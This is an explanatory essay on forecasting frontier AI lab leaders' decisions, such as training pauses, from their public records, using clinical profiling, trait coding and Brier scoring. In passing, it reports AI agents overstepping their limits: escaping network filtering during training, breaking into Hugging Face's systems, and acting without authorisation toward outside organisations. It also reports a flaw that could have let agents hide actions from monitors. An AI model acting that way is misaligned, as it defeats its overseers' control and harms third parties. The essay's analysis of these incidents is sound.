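# Forecasting AI lab decisions from leaders' public records

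## What is to be forecast, and from what evidence

Remote profiling, also known as at-a-distance assessment, means assessing a person's beliefs, motives or decision style without examining them. Governments have used it on foreign leaders since the Second World War, when the American Office of Strategic Services produced studies of Adolf Hitler, and political psychologists later built more formal versions for academic use. An analyst could apply the same methods to the people who run frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable AI models. These leaders may have to make decisions at short notice that affect many people, and outsiders would like to predict those decisions.

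Take one question of this kind. If an OpenAI model in training gets past its restrictions, will the company halt training within a week?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to be searching a stored, offline copy of the web. Instead it found a gap in the network's address filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring caught the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

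There is little reason to consult the record of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to forecast how the company will respond in the first hour or so after a top-priority alert, because an on-call team will be acting under a written rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from August, sets out the procedure. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

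The wider pause, however, went well beyond the run that had raised the alert, and pauses are expensive. OpenAI wrote that its earlier round of security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). That confidence is a judgement, and presumably somebody senior had to make it. If that was Altman, what he has said and done about risk, speed and rivals might help to predict the next pause.

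An analyst would work from a leader's public record, which consists of interviews, speeches, essays, posts, testimony, court filings and documented past decisions. The heads of frontier labs talk a great deal, so the record is long. But some of what looks like a leader's record belongs to the company. The August statement names "OpenAI" as its author, and the September statement refers to the people who decided on the pause only as "we". Altman's own words in Condon's report come from a social media post, in which he called a July incident "still the most severe event we've seen". An analyst who treats the August statement as a sample of Altman's thinking may be measuring a committee's thinking instead.

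### Five kinds of decision

A crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time and an outcome the organisation did not plan for. September's incident fits this definition. OpenAI's safety case for the run, an argument from evidence that it was safe to go ahead, assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Other important decisions at the labs are slower and better prepared. A forecaster needs to treat the two kinds separately, because a leader's habits under pressure may have little bearing on a choice that staff have been preparing for weeks.

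Outsiders ask about pausing more than any other decision, and the labs have made different choices about it. OpenAI halted some of its work after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. That August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

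A lab also has to decide whether to release a finished model or withhold it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it sets danger thresholds for its models. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI took 25 days and had a written threshold to work from, so the decision was more like ordinary policy than a crisis response. Both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first, so a forecaster has to specify whether that counts as "release".

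Disclosure is another decision to forecast. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company made six incidents public on 16 September, together with a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI had been slower to disclose another incident, and TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* accuses it of withholding that one. OpenAI answered that neither it nor the wider AI community yet has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. If that is right, disclosure depends heavily on the preferences of whoever decides, and it may show a leader's personal influence more clearly than decisions about pausing do.

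Governments can force a lab to choose between obeying and defying them. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so its declared position is compliance. Its response to a new demand during an emergency is harder to forecast, and politicians disagree on what to demand. US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), but in September President Donald Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

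The last decision is whether to break a published commitment, which is the hardest to score because a company can rewrite the commitment first. OpenAI wrote in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the same plan as a rewrite. A month later, in the middle of the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. An outsider could seemingly check whether a lab had done this, but the same text treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so a company could fall short of them without breaking a commitment.

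### What makes a statement a forecast

A forecast states the probability that an event anyone can check will happen by a given deadline. For example: "There is a 70% chance that, within seven days of its next publicly confirmed containment failure, OpenAI will announce a halt to all training of its most capable models." "Altman takes safety seriously when it counts" and its opposite are not forecasts, because they specify no checkable event, deadline or probability.

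The wording of a forecast question can change how it is scored. Radar Digital put the September suspension at 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. Condon reported that the decision to halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. Both can be true, since OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the rest of its training later. A question about a halt "within a week" resolves as yes on either account. If the deadline had been "within three days", two careful people could have scored the same forecast in opposite ways.

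The example is also conditional on another failure. Government profilers have long used this if-then form because they cannot know what situation a leader will face. The form is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until the condition is met.

A forecast can start, before any leader's profile is consulted, with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. OpenAI had serious incidents in July and September 2026 and halted some training after both, a rate of two out of two. Anthropic also disclosed a security incident that summer and argued against pausing; including that case makes the rate two out of three. Three cases are too few to support much confidence, and the rate can change greatly depending on which cases are treated as comparable. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by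 its agents, and counting all of that activity would give a far lower rate of pausing. Outsiders can also count only the incidents that somebody noticed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

Researchers often measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a pause that happens and a 30% chance to a disclosure that does not. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

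A good score alone does not show that a profile helped. The test is the profile's incremental validity, which is how much it improves prediction beyond what was already known. Imagine ten incidents at various labs, six of them followed by a pause. A forecaster who knows only the base rate would say 60% each time and score 0.24. A profiler then sorts the ten cases by the leader's character. The leaders judged cautious paused in four cases out of five, and the others in two out of five. Forecasts of 80% and 40% would have scored 0.20, so the profile improved the score by 0.04. But if the labs with cautious leaders were also the labs with a written rule on pausing, anyone who had read the rules could have made the same split, and the profile's incremental validity over the rules would be zero.

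### Four views of where to look

People who try to predict what leaders will do disagree about what to study. Psychiatrists and intelligence analysts in the older tradition study a leader's life history because they believe it shows character, and that someone who has responded to setbacks and rivals in a certain way for decades will probably do so again. Political psychologists who count and code words distrust such life histories. They think different coders can measure a leader's decision style, and agree on the result, by applying fixed scoring rules to what the leader says.

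A newer idea is that a language model, given enough of a leader's words, can play the leader and answer questions about situations that have not yet come up. Many researchers who study organisations doubt that the person matters much. They would look at who owns the company, what the law requires and what rivals are doing, and expect most people in the same job to do much the same thing.

Forecasters disagree on three questions. The first is whether leaders' public words match their private beliefs. Word-scoring and role-playing both depend at least loosely on that match, because a model trained on statements meant for investors and regulators may learn to imitate a press office. Life-history analysts can use past decisions instead, but they then have to trust their own interpretation of those decisions. The second question is whether profiles have ever predicted decisions or have only explained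 them afterwards. The third is how much freedom a lab leader has, since even the best possible profile of Altman would not help forecast a decision he does not control.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused and Anthropic carried on. Someone forecasting from public posture would have expected the opposite, because Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two. Incentives don't easily explain the difference either, since both companies were heading for stock market listings and faced the same race. The plainest explanation may be that the Hugging Face break-in had happened to OpenAI, a fact about its situation that was available to anyone who read the news.

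### How little direct evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published a study that derives forecasts from an AI lab leader's public record and scores them against what the leader then did. The nearest work is *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), a method paper for researchers who study organisations. It describes language-model personas of chief executives, built from material such as interviews and news articles. Software scored the source texts from 0 to 10 on five moral dimensions (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and the researchers made four versions of each persona by varying the data they supplied. The moral scores describe what an executive appears to value. Using them to forecast a specific decision, such as a pause by a given date, is a further step that needs testing on the heads of AI labs.

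Journalists have gone further in describing the individuals, but without scores. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses a book by the reporter Kevin Roose into short sketches of what drives three leaders. It portrays Dario Amodei of Anthropic as believing that he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. It describes Altman as "the biggest, fastest, at almost any cost", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist forced into a race he did not want.

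These readings may be fair, but it is hard to forecast from them. Anthropic's refusal to pause fits a man who must get there first, but a pause would have fitted the same man's fear of a catastrophe. The sketch of Altman seems to suggest that he would not pause, but OpenAI had halted training twice in the three months before VandeHei's piece appeared. The word "almost" allows for those halts. Hassabis's reluctance to race could support a prediction that he would welcome a pause, or that he would feel too far behind to accept one.

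Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other leaders, chiefly heads of state and the chief executives of ordinary companies, and nobody has tested whether it applies to the heads of AI labs. The labs' own decisions are still too few to test this, with only three real cases counted here. Even with the ten incidents in the invented example, one different outcome in each group would have left both groups pausing three times out of five, eliminating the profile's advantage.

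## The case for profiles drawn from life history

Governments have mostly relied on the oldest of these approaches, the clinical profile, in which a psychiatrist, psychologist or analyst uses a leader's life history to write a judgement of their character and likely conduct. Its best-known practitioner was Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1965, founded its unit for studying foreign leaders and stayed for 21 years.

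Post (2003), in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, describes personality as a pattern of behaviour that stays consistent over time and across many kinds of situation. He thought the pattern formed early, and that many leaders settle on an ambition in adolescence and pursue it for life. As a boy, Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who later made peace with Israel, imitated Gandhi by wrapping himself in a sheet, fasting and leading a goat around. Post saw this as an early sign of the peacemaker he became, though a biographer who knows what a leader went on to do can usually find a childhood episode that fits. Post argued that by adulthood, other things being equal, the best guide to what people will do is what they did last time in similar circumstances.

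Post also believed that stress exaggerates character. Someone slightly indecisive may manage well for decades and then freeze in a crisis, when the information is contradictory and the decision cannot wait. A suspicious person may start to see plots. Age has the same effect, because people "do not mellow but become more like themselves". If he was right, profiles should be most useful in a crisis. But he supported the claim with clinical experience and examples, and did not count how often leaders under stress had behaved out of character.

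Stanley Renshon, a political scientist trained in psychoanalysis, argues for studying a leader's whole life because measuring a trait or two, though quicker, doesn't reveal the motive behind it. A president who accumulates political capital may want power, or to do good, or to prove his worth, and he will use the capital differently in each case. In *Psychoanalyzing Presidents Without a Couch*, Renshon gives the example of Bill Clinton, whom reporters described in 1992 as a man who needed to be liked. Renshon thought this description fitted badly with Clinton's high self-confidence, public flashes of anger and long list of enemies.

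Supporters of the clinical view treat character as only a partial explanation. Post and his co-authors adopt four conditions from the political scientist Fred Greenstein under which personality matters most: the leader holds a strategic position, the situation is ambiguous or unstable, there is no clear precedent or routine, and the response takes spontaneity or unusual effort. OpenAI's response in the first half hour after an alert doesn't meet these conditions, because staff follow a written rule. The decision to extend September's pause to other training comes closer to meeting them.

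### From a life story to a prediction

Post's procedure begins with two timelines, one for the leader's life and one for the nation's history. The analyst lays them side by side to see how old the leader was when each public event happened. The analyst then writes a biography that deliberately varies in detail. It may cover several years in one sentence and a single afternoon in several pages, if that was when the future leader first won or lost something important. The analyst looks closely at heroes, mentors and early failures. For the head of an AI lab, the history of the industry would presumably replace the nation's.

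The material for these profiles came from authorised and hostile biographies, press profiles, broadcasts and secret reporting. Post liked to compare flattering biographies with unflattering ones because the difference showed how the leader wished to appear. According to Post's *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979), the richest source was interviews with officials and others who had dealt with the leader in person. An outsider working from a lab leader's public record would lack most such interviews.

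The analyst next looks for recurring conduct and the issues that provoke it. Chiang Ching-kuo, president of Taiwan, took expert advice on the economy and was objective about it. Post thought he could not be as objective about mainland China, because his political mentor had been his father, Chiang Kai-shek. A single estimate of his objectivity, averaged across the two issues, would therefore have been wrong for both.

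Renshon describes how such a pattern emerges. He read newspapers and other documents for three hours a day or more and filed what he found, including the odd fact that George W. Bush had spent some of the last hours of his 2000 campaign in Tennessee, his opponent's home state. Renshon later saw the same defiance when Bush challenged the United Nations to show backbone over Iraq, and when he renominated a contested judge. He called the pattern "right back at you". It has the merit of being specific enough to be proved wrong, but Renshon lists the occasions that fit and doesn't count the times Bush took the conventional course, so nobody can tell how often to expect the defiance.

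The analyst next assesses the leader's decision style, including how much information he wants, whether he acts early or waits, and whether he keeps his word. Post linked the answers to clinical personality types. He expected an obsessive-compulsive leader to delay in a crisis, choose a middle course and then honour the commitment, a paranoid leader to tend to strike first, and a narcissistic leader to drop commitments when circumstances changed. He also warned against inferring a narcissistic leader's real beliefs from speeches, since such a leader chooses his words for effect.

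Personality labels such as "narcissistic" are the weakest part of the method. Post thought narcissistic personalities were so common in public life that removing them would noticeably reduce the number of public figures. A label that fits so many leaders does little to distinguish them. Kenneth Dekleva, a psychiatrist who has profiled several heads of state, makes a similar complaint in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018), where he says that calling leaders narcissistic is a bit like calling bright people smart. A forecaster can instead use observations of behavior, such as whether an executive has tended to delay or has kept written promises that became expensive. These are matters of record and require no diagnosis.

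The analyst also studies the leader's advisers, because a leader's errors depend partly on who dares to correct them. Post gives an example from 1982, when Iraq's war with Iran was going badly and Saddam Hussein asked his cabinet for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily. Saddam had him killed, and the remaining ministers all agreed that Saddam should stay. Post concluded that a leader who got so little honest advice was liable to miscalculate even when he reasoned carefully.

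The analyst considers the future only in the last part of Post's outline, headed "Outlook". This part relates the leader's personality to the main issues, states which way the psychological factors point, and tries to predict how the leader will deal with rivals and other leaders. The outline does not call for a deadline or a probability, so the analyst usually produces a conditional tendency, such as that the leader is likely to lean a certain way under a certain kind of pressure.

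### The predictions on record

The founding example is a wartime report on Hitler. In the spring of 1943 William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what kind of man Hitler was and what he might do "if things begin to go against him". Langer had three researchers search the published literature while he interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had met Hitler. He delivered the report that autumn. In the final chapter he considered eight ways Hitler's career might end: natural death, flight to a neutral country, death in battle, assassination, insanity, a military revolt, capture, and suicide. He judged suicide the most plausible. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945.

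Langer judged suicide the most plausible of eight outcomes for Hitler about a year and a half before it happened. How much credit he deserves depends heavily on how confident he was, which he didn't say. If "most plausible" meant 40%, his squared error on the question of suicide would be 0.36. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the eight outcomes would have given suicide 12.5%, for an error of 0.77. A forecast of 50% would have beaten both, with an error of 0.25. Admirers also credit Langer with foreseeing the officers' plot of July 1944. His list did include a military revolt, but it covered most of the likely outcomes for a dictator losing a war.

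The CIA's best-known success was its profiles of Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin. In August 1978, as President Jimmy Carter prepared to host the two men at Camp David, he asked the agency to brief him in depth on their personalities. Post's unit had written a study of each man the year before. In the Sadat study, distributed in April 1977, the analysts judged that he saw himself as a grand strategist, would make tactical concessions if persuaded that his larger goals were safe, and often overruled his advisers. That November Sadat flew to Jerusalem against his advisers' objections. The trip fitted the description well, although Post does not claim that anyone had forecast it.

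Begin was harder to assess. In their July 1977 study, the analysts asked whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could learn to compromise. This was the question that would matter most at the summit, and they left it unanswered. In their 1978 update they emphasized his growing rigidity. Begin then signed the accords, contrary to what that emphasis suggested. Post attributed this to the special circumstances of Camp David, which he said had temporarily narrowed the differences between the two men.

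They mainly gave Carter advice on handling the two men. A third paper dealt with the difficulty of negotiating at once with Sadat, who hated detail, and Begin, who was preoccupied with it. Carter acted as go-between and kept their direct contact to a minimum. Afterwards he said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. In 2013, when the CIA released the Camp David documents, he said they had convinced him that American expectations were too low, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. This is good evidence that Carter found the intelligence useful. It does not show that the profiles were accurate forecasts, because he used them to change the outcome, and nobody knows how the summit would have gone without them.

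The 1977 studies also show that a profiler can profile the wrong person. After reading the paper on Sadat, Carter asked for one on Shimon Peres, whom most people expected to become Israel's next prime minister. Post's staff were still writing the first draft when Begin won the election.

Saddam Hussein is a harder test, because Post gave his assessment publicly before the outcome was known. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations authorised force unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January 1991. In December 1990, Post told the House Armed Services Committee in *Explaining Saddam* (Post, 1990) that this was a rare moment when one man's personality was of "determinative significance".

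Post had searched Saddam's career for reversals and found several. In 1975 Saddam gave up full control of a disputed waterway so that Iran would stop supplying Kurdish rebels. In 1982 he offered to end the war with Iran that he had started. In August 1990 he accepted Iran's terms because he needed the 500,000 troops tied up on that border. He had also recently released his foreign hostages, once he saw that holding them was uniting his opponents. Post concluded from this history that Saddam was a survivor with no wish for martyrdom. Post thought he could reverse himself again over Kuwait, but only if he believed that staying would destroy his power and reputation and that leaving would preserve them.

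Saddam stayed, and the American-led coalition drove his army out. Whether Post was wrong depends on how one interprets his condition for a reversal. In his 2003 account, he suggests that Saddam was elated by Palestinian support, had trapped himself with absolute promises, and doubted that the Americans would stop at Iraq's border even if he withdrew. If so, the condition was never met, and the forecast was consistent with what happened. It would also have been consistent with Saddam leaving, because Post allowed for at least four courses of action: a tactical retreat, holding on if retreat meant dishonour, unrestrained violence if cornered, and covert support for terrorism if blocked. The likely course depended on what Saddam privately believed, which nobody could check in time. During the war, the Los Angeles Times' *TV and the Gulf War* questioned the value of such expertise, given how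 badly the White House had failed to anticipate Saddam.

Post made one claim that could have been proved wrong. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov and others thought Saddam had a "Masada complex" and would rather die than yield. Post replied that Saddam would not fight to the death if he had a way out. In December 2003 American soldiers found Saddam hiding in a hole in the ground, and he surrendered. That favours Post's reading over Primakov's, though the surrender came thirteen years later and in a different war.

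The agency's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide caused it more trouble. Aristide was Haiti's elected president, in exile since a coup in 1991. In October 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to restore him to office, CIA officials briefed members of Congress on a profile that portrayed him as unstable. It drew partly on claims about his medical history, which journalists then failed to confirm. Aristide returned in October 1994 with the support of an American-led force, and handed over office to an elected successor in February 1996. His defenders can cite that handover and his critics the turmoil of his later presidency, but the profile is hard to test against either because what became public described him without making a dated prediction. The case does show how much damage one bad biographical fact can do. A clinical profile is a connected story, so a reader can't easily remove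 a false episode and see which conclusions still hold.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. Post told The GW Hatchet (2003) that almost all his work was classified, and Camp David was one of the few studies he could discuss. A successful profile that pleased a president is more likely to become public than a mediocre one, although embarrassing ones also leak, as Aristide's did. Dekleva, who is sympathetic and has written profiles with Post, acknowledges that some of Post's predictions were wrong and that nobody has rigorously tested the outcomes of this kind of work.

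Loose wording makes hits even harder to count. Analysts in Post's unit once concluded that René Barrientos, the president of Bolivia, would probably "burn himself out before his time" because he needed to prove himself as a man. Barrientos died soon afterwards, when he flew his helicopter into a power line. Post told the story half as a joke, in a list of leaders who had met with misfortune just as his unit was studying them. A scorer would have to decide whether the crash counts as a hit, since a heart attack or a coup ten years later would have fit the prediction about as well.

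### A checklist in place of a narrative

Aubrey Immelman, a psychologist in Minnesota, has tried to make the method depend less on one writer's judgement. He adapted Theodore Millon's personality theory into an inventory of diagnostic criteria. The analyst collects biographies and press reports, marks the criteria that the evidence supports, and adds up the marks to see which personality patterns stand out, such as Ambitious, Dominant, Conscientious or Accommodating.

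Griebie (2021), in *The Influence of Personality on Presidential Leadership Style*, a thesis that Immelman supervised, counts 34 classifications, ranging from normal to maladaptive. They cover eight areas of functioning, including outward behaviour, treatment of other people, style of thinking, self-image and mood. Griebie argues that this breadth makes the inventory suitable for people who reach power by an unusual route, such as Donald Trump, whom she studies. That would also help with lab leaders, since few of them resemble career politicians.

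The checklist has an advantage over Post's essays because two analysts can mark the same file separately and then find exactly where they disagree. If a biography turns out to be false, they can delete the marks that depend on it and recalculate the total, which would have been useful with Aristide. The checklist doesn't protect them from a story that ten newspapers have copied from one another. Because many of the criteria come from psychiatry, using it on a living executive also comes close to violating the Goldwater Rule, which bars American psychiatrists from giving professional opinions on public figures they have not examined.

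The larger gap is between the scores and any future decision. Griebie linked Trump's personality patterns to a leadership style by what she calls "deductive, rational-intuitive" reasoning. She suggests, for instance, that a charismatic style probably combines the Outgoing and Ambitious patterns. That may be sensible, but it only infers one description from another. An analyst who wanted to know whether an Ambitious and Conscientious chief executive would halt a training run would still have to guess, much as Post did.

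### Portraits of the people who run AI labs

Journalists have started to write short clinical profiles of AI leaders, usually without the clinical method. VandeHei's sketches, drawn from Kevin Roose's book, call Amodei "the survivalist", Altman "the seller" and Hassabis "the scientist", and each ends with a line that begins "Read him as". Those lines fit almost any decision, but the biographical details behind them are more interesting and are the kind Post used in his profiles.

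Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Post looked for this sort of evidence about a leader's heroes, but Szilard's example is hard to base a forecast on. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to keep it secret. Later he drafted the letter that led the United States to build the bomb, then fought to restrain its use. An analyst could cite him to explain why Amodei withheld a model, why he rushed to build one, or why he lobbied for limits on everyone.

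In the sketch of Altman, many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. This claim is about conduct, so a researcher could test it by comparing what Altman told investors, staff and legislators about the same subject in the same month. People who have fallen out with him are not neutral witnesses, but if they are right, his public statements are poor evidence of his intentions. VandeHei concludes that Altman's purpose is "the mystery", which leaves a forecaster with nothing to extrapolate from.

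Hassabis once expected that scientists and world leaders would govern the lab that built advanced AI, and that the public would see the results only after the big problems had been solved. This suggests he would be inclined to withhold a dangerous model. But VandeHei adds that Hassabis sold his company to Google, doubted the approach his rivals used to get ahead, and is now hurrying to catch up.

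The Information's 2026 reporting on Amodei is closer to what Post's procedure requires, because it describes a decision. At a meeting with investors and advisers, a director proposed a campaign to emphasise AI's benefits, like those other technology giants ran in their boom years. Amodei refused, saying that "the stakes here are more existential", according to someone present. Anthropic later ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. The Information also reports that Amodei has largely ignored advice from outside a tight inner circle.

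Post would have treated this as evidence about decision style and advisers. It suggests that pressure from investors alone would not move Amodei much in a crisis, and that an analyst should find out who is in his inner circle and what they think about pausing. But it is only one refusal, it concerned publicity, and there was no emergency at the time. Post had several of Saddam's reversals to study and still could not predict what Saddam would do next.

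To turn a "read him as" line into a forecast, the analyst has to say which outcomes it makes unlikely. VandeHei's line on Amodei is that he "must get there before the reckless do". If that is his strongest motive, he should be very reluctant to stop while his rivals continue. A testable version would be: "If Anthropic publicly confirms before the end of 2027 that one of its models has escaped containment during training, and no other frontier lab has training on hold at the time, there is a 20% chance that Anthropic will announce within 14 days that it is halting all training of its most capable models."

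Another analyst might read the same biography, expect Amodei's fear of catastrophe to prevail, and put the chance of a halt at 60%. One forecast will turn out closer than the other. If Anthropic carries on, the first analyst's squared error is 0.04 and the second's is 0.36. If it halts, the errors are 0.64 and 0.16.

A good score here would not prove much for the life history, because Anthropic declined to pause in August 2026 and anyone who remembered that might also have said 20%. A better test would use a question that precedent doesn't already answer. VandeHei leaves one open when he writes that "the reckless" could mean either China or Altman. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind both stopped training for a month and the Chinese labs did not. Amodei could safely join the pause if he mainly fears Altman, but he would probably keep training if he mainly fears China. August is a weak guide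 to this case, since OpenAI had halted only part of its work and Google DeepMind had announced nothing comparable. An analyst who believes that Amodei's life shows which rival he fears more should be willing to give a probability that Anthropic would join.

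## The case for scoring what leaders say

Two analysts can read the same biography of Amodei and disagree about which rival he fears more, with no agreed way to settle it. Some political psychologists instead use content analysis, scoring text by fixed rules so that different coders, or a program, reach the same numbers. If two coders get different numbers, they can find the sentence that caused the difference and check who misapplied the rule.

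Counting also puts leaders on a common scale. Post could call Saddam a survivor, but he had no way to show that Saddam was more of a survivor than other dictators. Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist at Syracuse University, has spent much of her career on this problem. Without scores, she says in the Maxwell School's *What Makes Them Tick?* (2013), "we're all just writing biographies that make comparisons and generalizations difficult". Researchers can also test whether the scores predict what leaders do later.

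Hermann became interested in leaders' personalities as a graduate student, when she had to simulate the outbreak of the First World War. She read biographies of the leaders of 1914, estimated how each man would have scored on a standard personality inventory, and gave the same inventory to student volunteers. The students then played the leaders in a crisis whose names and details she had disguised. When the students closely resembled the leaders they played, war broke out at the same point as in 1914. When the match was looser, they called a conference and settled the dispute. This suggests that personality made a difference, but the study was a summer project, and Hermann had never met the men whose scores she estimated.

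Later methods used leaders' own words instead of the inventory. They assume that what people say is related to what they think, and that what they think is related to what they do, as Dyson and Parent (2018) state openly in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*. Speechwriters and audiences can weaken the link between what leaders say and what they think, but the assumption doesn't require leaders to be frank, only that their choice of words differs from other people's in some regular way.

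### Seven traits from unscripted talk

Hermann's method, Leadership Trait Analysis, scores seven traits from a leader's spontaneous remarks. She prefers interviews to speeches because staff often draft speeches, while a leader answering a reporter has little time to choose words. She recommends at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, spread over different dates, topics and settings. One long podcast with the head of an AI lab could provide enough words, but not that variety.

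| Trait | What the coder counts |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Share of verbs in which the speaker or the speaker's group plans or starts an action |
| Need for power | Share of verbs about attacking, advising or influencing others, or about reputation |
| Self-confidence | Share of uses of "I", "me" and "my" in which the speaker starts something, acts as an authority or receives praise |
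| Conceptual complexity | Words such as "possibility" as a share of those words plus words such as "absolutely" |
| Task focus | Words about getting work done, such as "plan", as a share of those words plus words about people's feelings and relationships, such as "appreciation" |
| Distrust of others | Share of nouns for outsiders that come with a suspicion that they intend harm |
| In-group bias | Share of references to the speaker's own group that praise it, stress its strength or urge its defence |

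Each score is a proportion between 0 and 1, and it means little until the analyst compares it with other leaders' scores. White, in *Profiling the President*, compares Donald Trump with 284 world leaders and, separately, with 18 American ones. White calls a score high if it is at least one standard deviation above the group's mean, and low if it is at least one below. (The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread.)

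Suppose a chief executive uses 52 high-complexity words and 48 low-complexity ones, for a score of 0.52. If the comparison group has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.06, anything below 0.53 is low, so she counts as a black-and-white thinker. If the group's mean were 0.55 with the same standard deviation, she would count as moderate.

The choice of comparison group therefore matters a lot. Hermann told the Maxwell School that the 31 Iranian leaders she had studied were twice as likely as leaders elsewhere to see things in shades of grey. Engineers may also say "approximately" more often than presidents, simply because of their work. An analyst of lab leaders would need a comparison group of technology executives. Building this group should be feasible, since one of Hermann's doctoral students used the same method to profile 152 leaders of international charities and campaign groups.

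The analyst then combines the traits to answer three questions about leadership style. Need for power and belief in control indicate whether a leader challenges constraints or respects them. Conceptual complexity and self-confidence indicate how open the leader is to new information. The remaining traits relate to motivation, especially whether the leader cares more about solving the problem or keeping relationships intact. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible styles.

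An "expansionist" leader, for example, challenges constraints, is closed to information, and focuses on the problem. White puts Trump in this category. A "charismatic" leader also challenges constraints but is open to information and focuses on relationships. An "opportunistic" leader respects constraints, listens, and looks for what is feasible.

If a model escaped its restrictions, an expansionist chief executive would presumably treat a regulator's objection as an obstacle, while an opportunistic one would first find out what the board and staff would accept. An analyst could state these expectations before the event. But these leadership styles are less precise than the scores behind them. Two leaders who differ by a hundredth of a point on one trait can fall into different categories, and someone who is moderate on every trait doesn't clearly fit any category.

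### The operational code

A leader's operational code is a set of beliefs about how hostile the political world is and which actions work in it. The term comes from Nathan Leites, who worked at the RAND Corporation after the Second World War and studied the Bolsheviks because American officials wanted help understanding how Soviet leaders negotiated. His study was long and discursive, and it covered one group.

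In *The "Operational Code"*, George (1967) restated Leites's themes as ten questions that any political leader has to answer. Five are philosophical questions about whether politics is mainly harmony or conflict, whether one can be optimistic about getting what one wants, how predictable the future is, how much control one has over it, and how much depends on chance. The other five are instrumental questions about how to choose goals, pursue them, handle risk, time actions, and select means.

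George recommended answering these questions from speeches, writings, biographies and anything else available. His method had the same weakness as Post's, because the answers depended on who was reading. In *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis*, Walker, Schafer and Young (1998) replaced the reader's judgement with a set of rules called the Verbs in Context System, which they tried out on Jimmy Carter.

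A coder using these rules looks for transitive verbs, meaning those that describe somebody doing something to somebody else. The coder first notes whether the subject is the speaker's own side ("self") or anyone else ("other"), then decides whether the verb is cooperative or hostile and whether it describes words or a deed. Deeds get more extreme values than words. The examples below are invented.

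| Value | Category | Example with "self" as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Punish | "We cut off their access to our models." |
| −2 | Threaten | "We warned them that we would sue." |
| −1 | Oppose | "We reject the regulator's demand." |
| +1 | Support | "We back the new safety bill." |
| +2 | Promise | "We promised the government early access." |
| +3 | Reward | "We gave outside testers our best model." |

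Dyson and Parent quote Vladimir Putin, who once told interviewers, "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is "we", and using force is a hostile deed, so the coder records a −3 for self.

The coder repeats this for every suitable verb and combines the results into indices. Researchers treat three of these as the master beliefs. P-1, the first philosophical belief, measures how friendly the leader thinks other people are. I-1, the first instrumental belief, measures how cooperative the leader's strategy is. P-4 measures how much the leader feels in control of events.

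P-1 = (cooperative statements about others − hostile statements about others) ÷ all statements about others

I-1 = (cooperative statements about self − hostile statements about self) ÷ all statements about self

P-4 = statements about self ÷ (statements about self + statements about others)

P-1 and I-1 run from −1 to +1, and P-4 runs from 0 to 1. Their formulas use only each verb's sign or subject. Other indices use the values from −3 to +3 to measure how intense the cooperation or hostility is.

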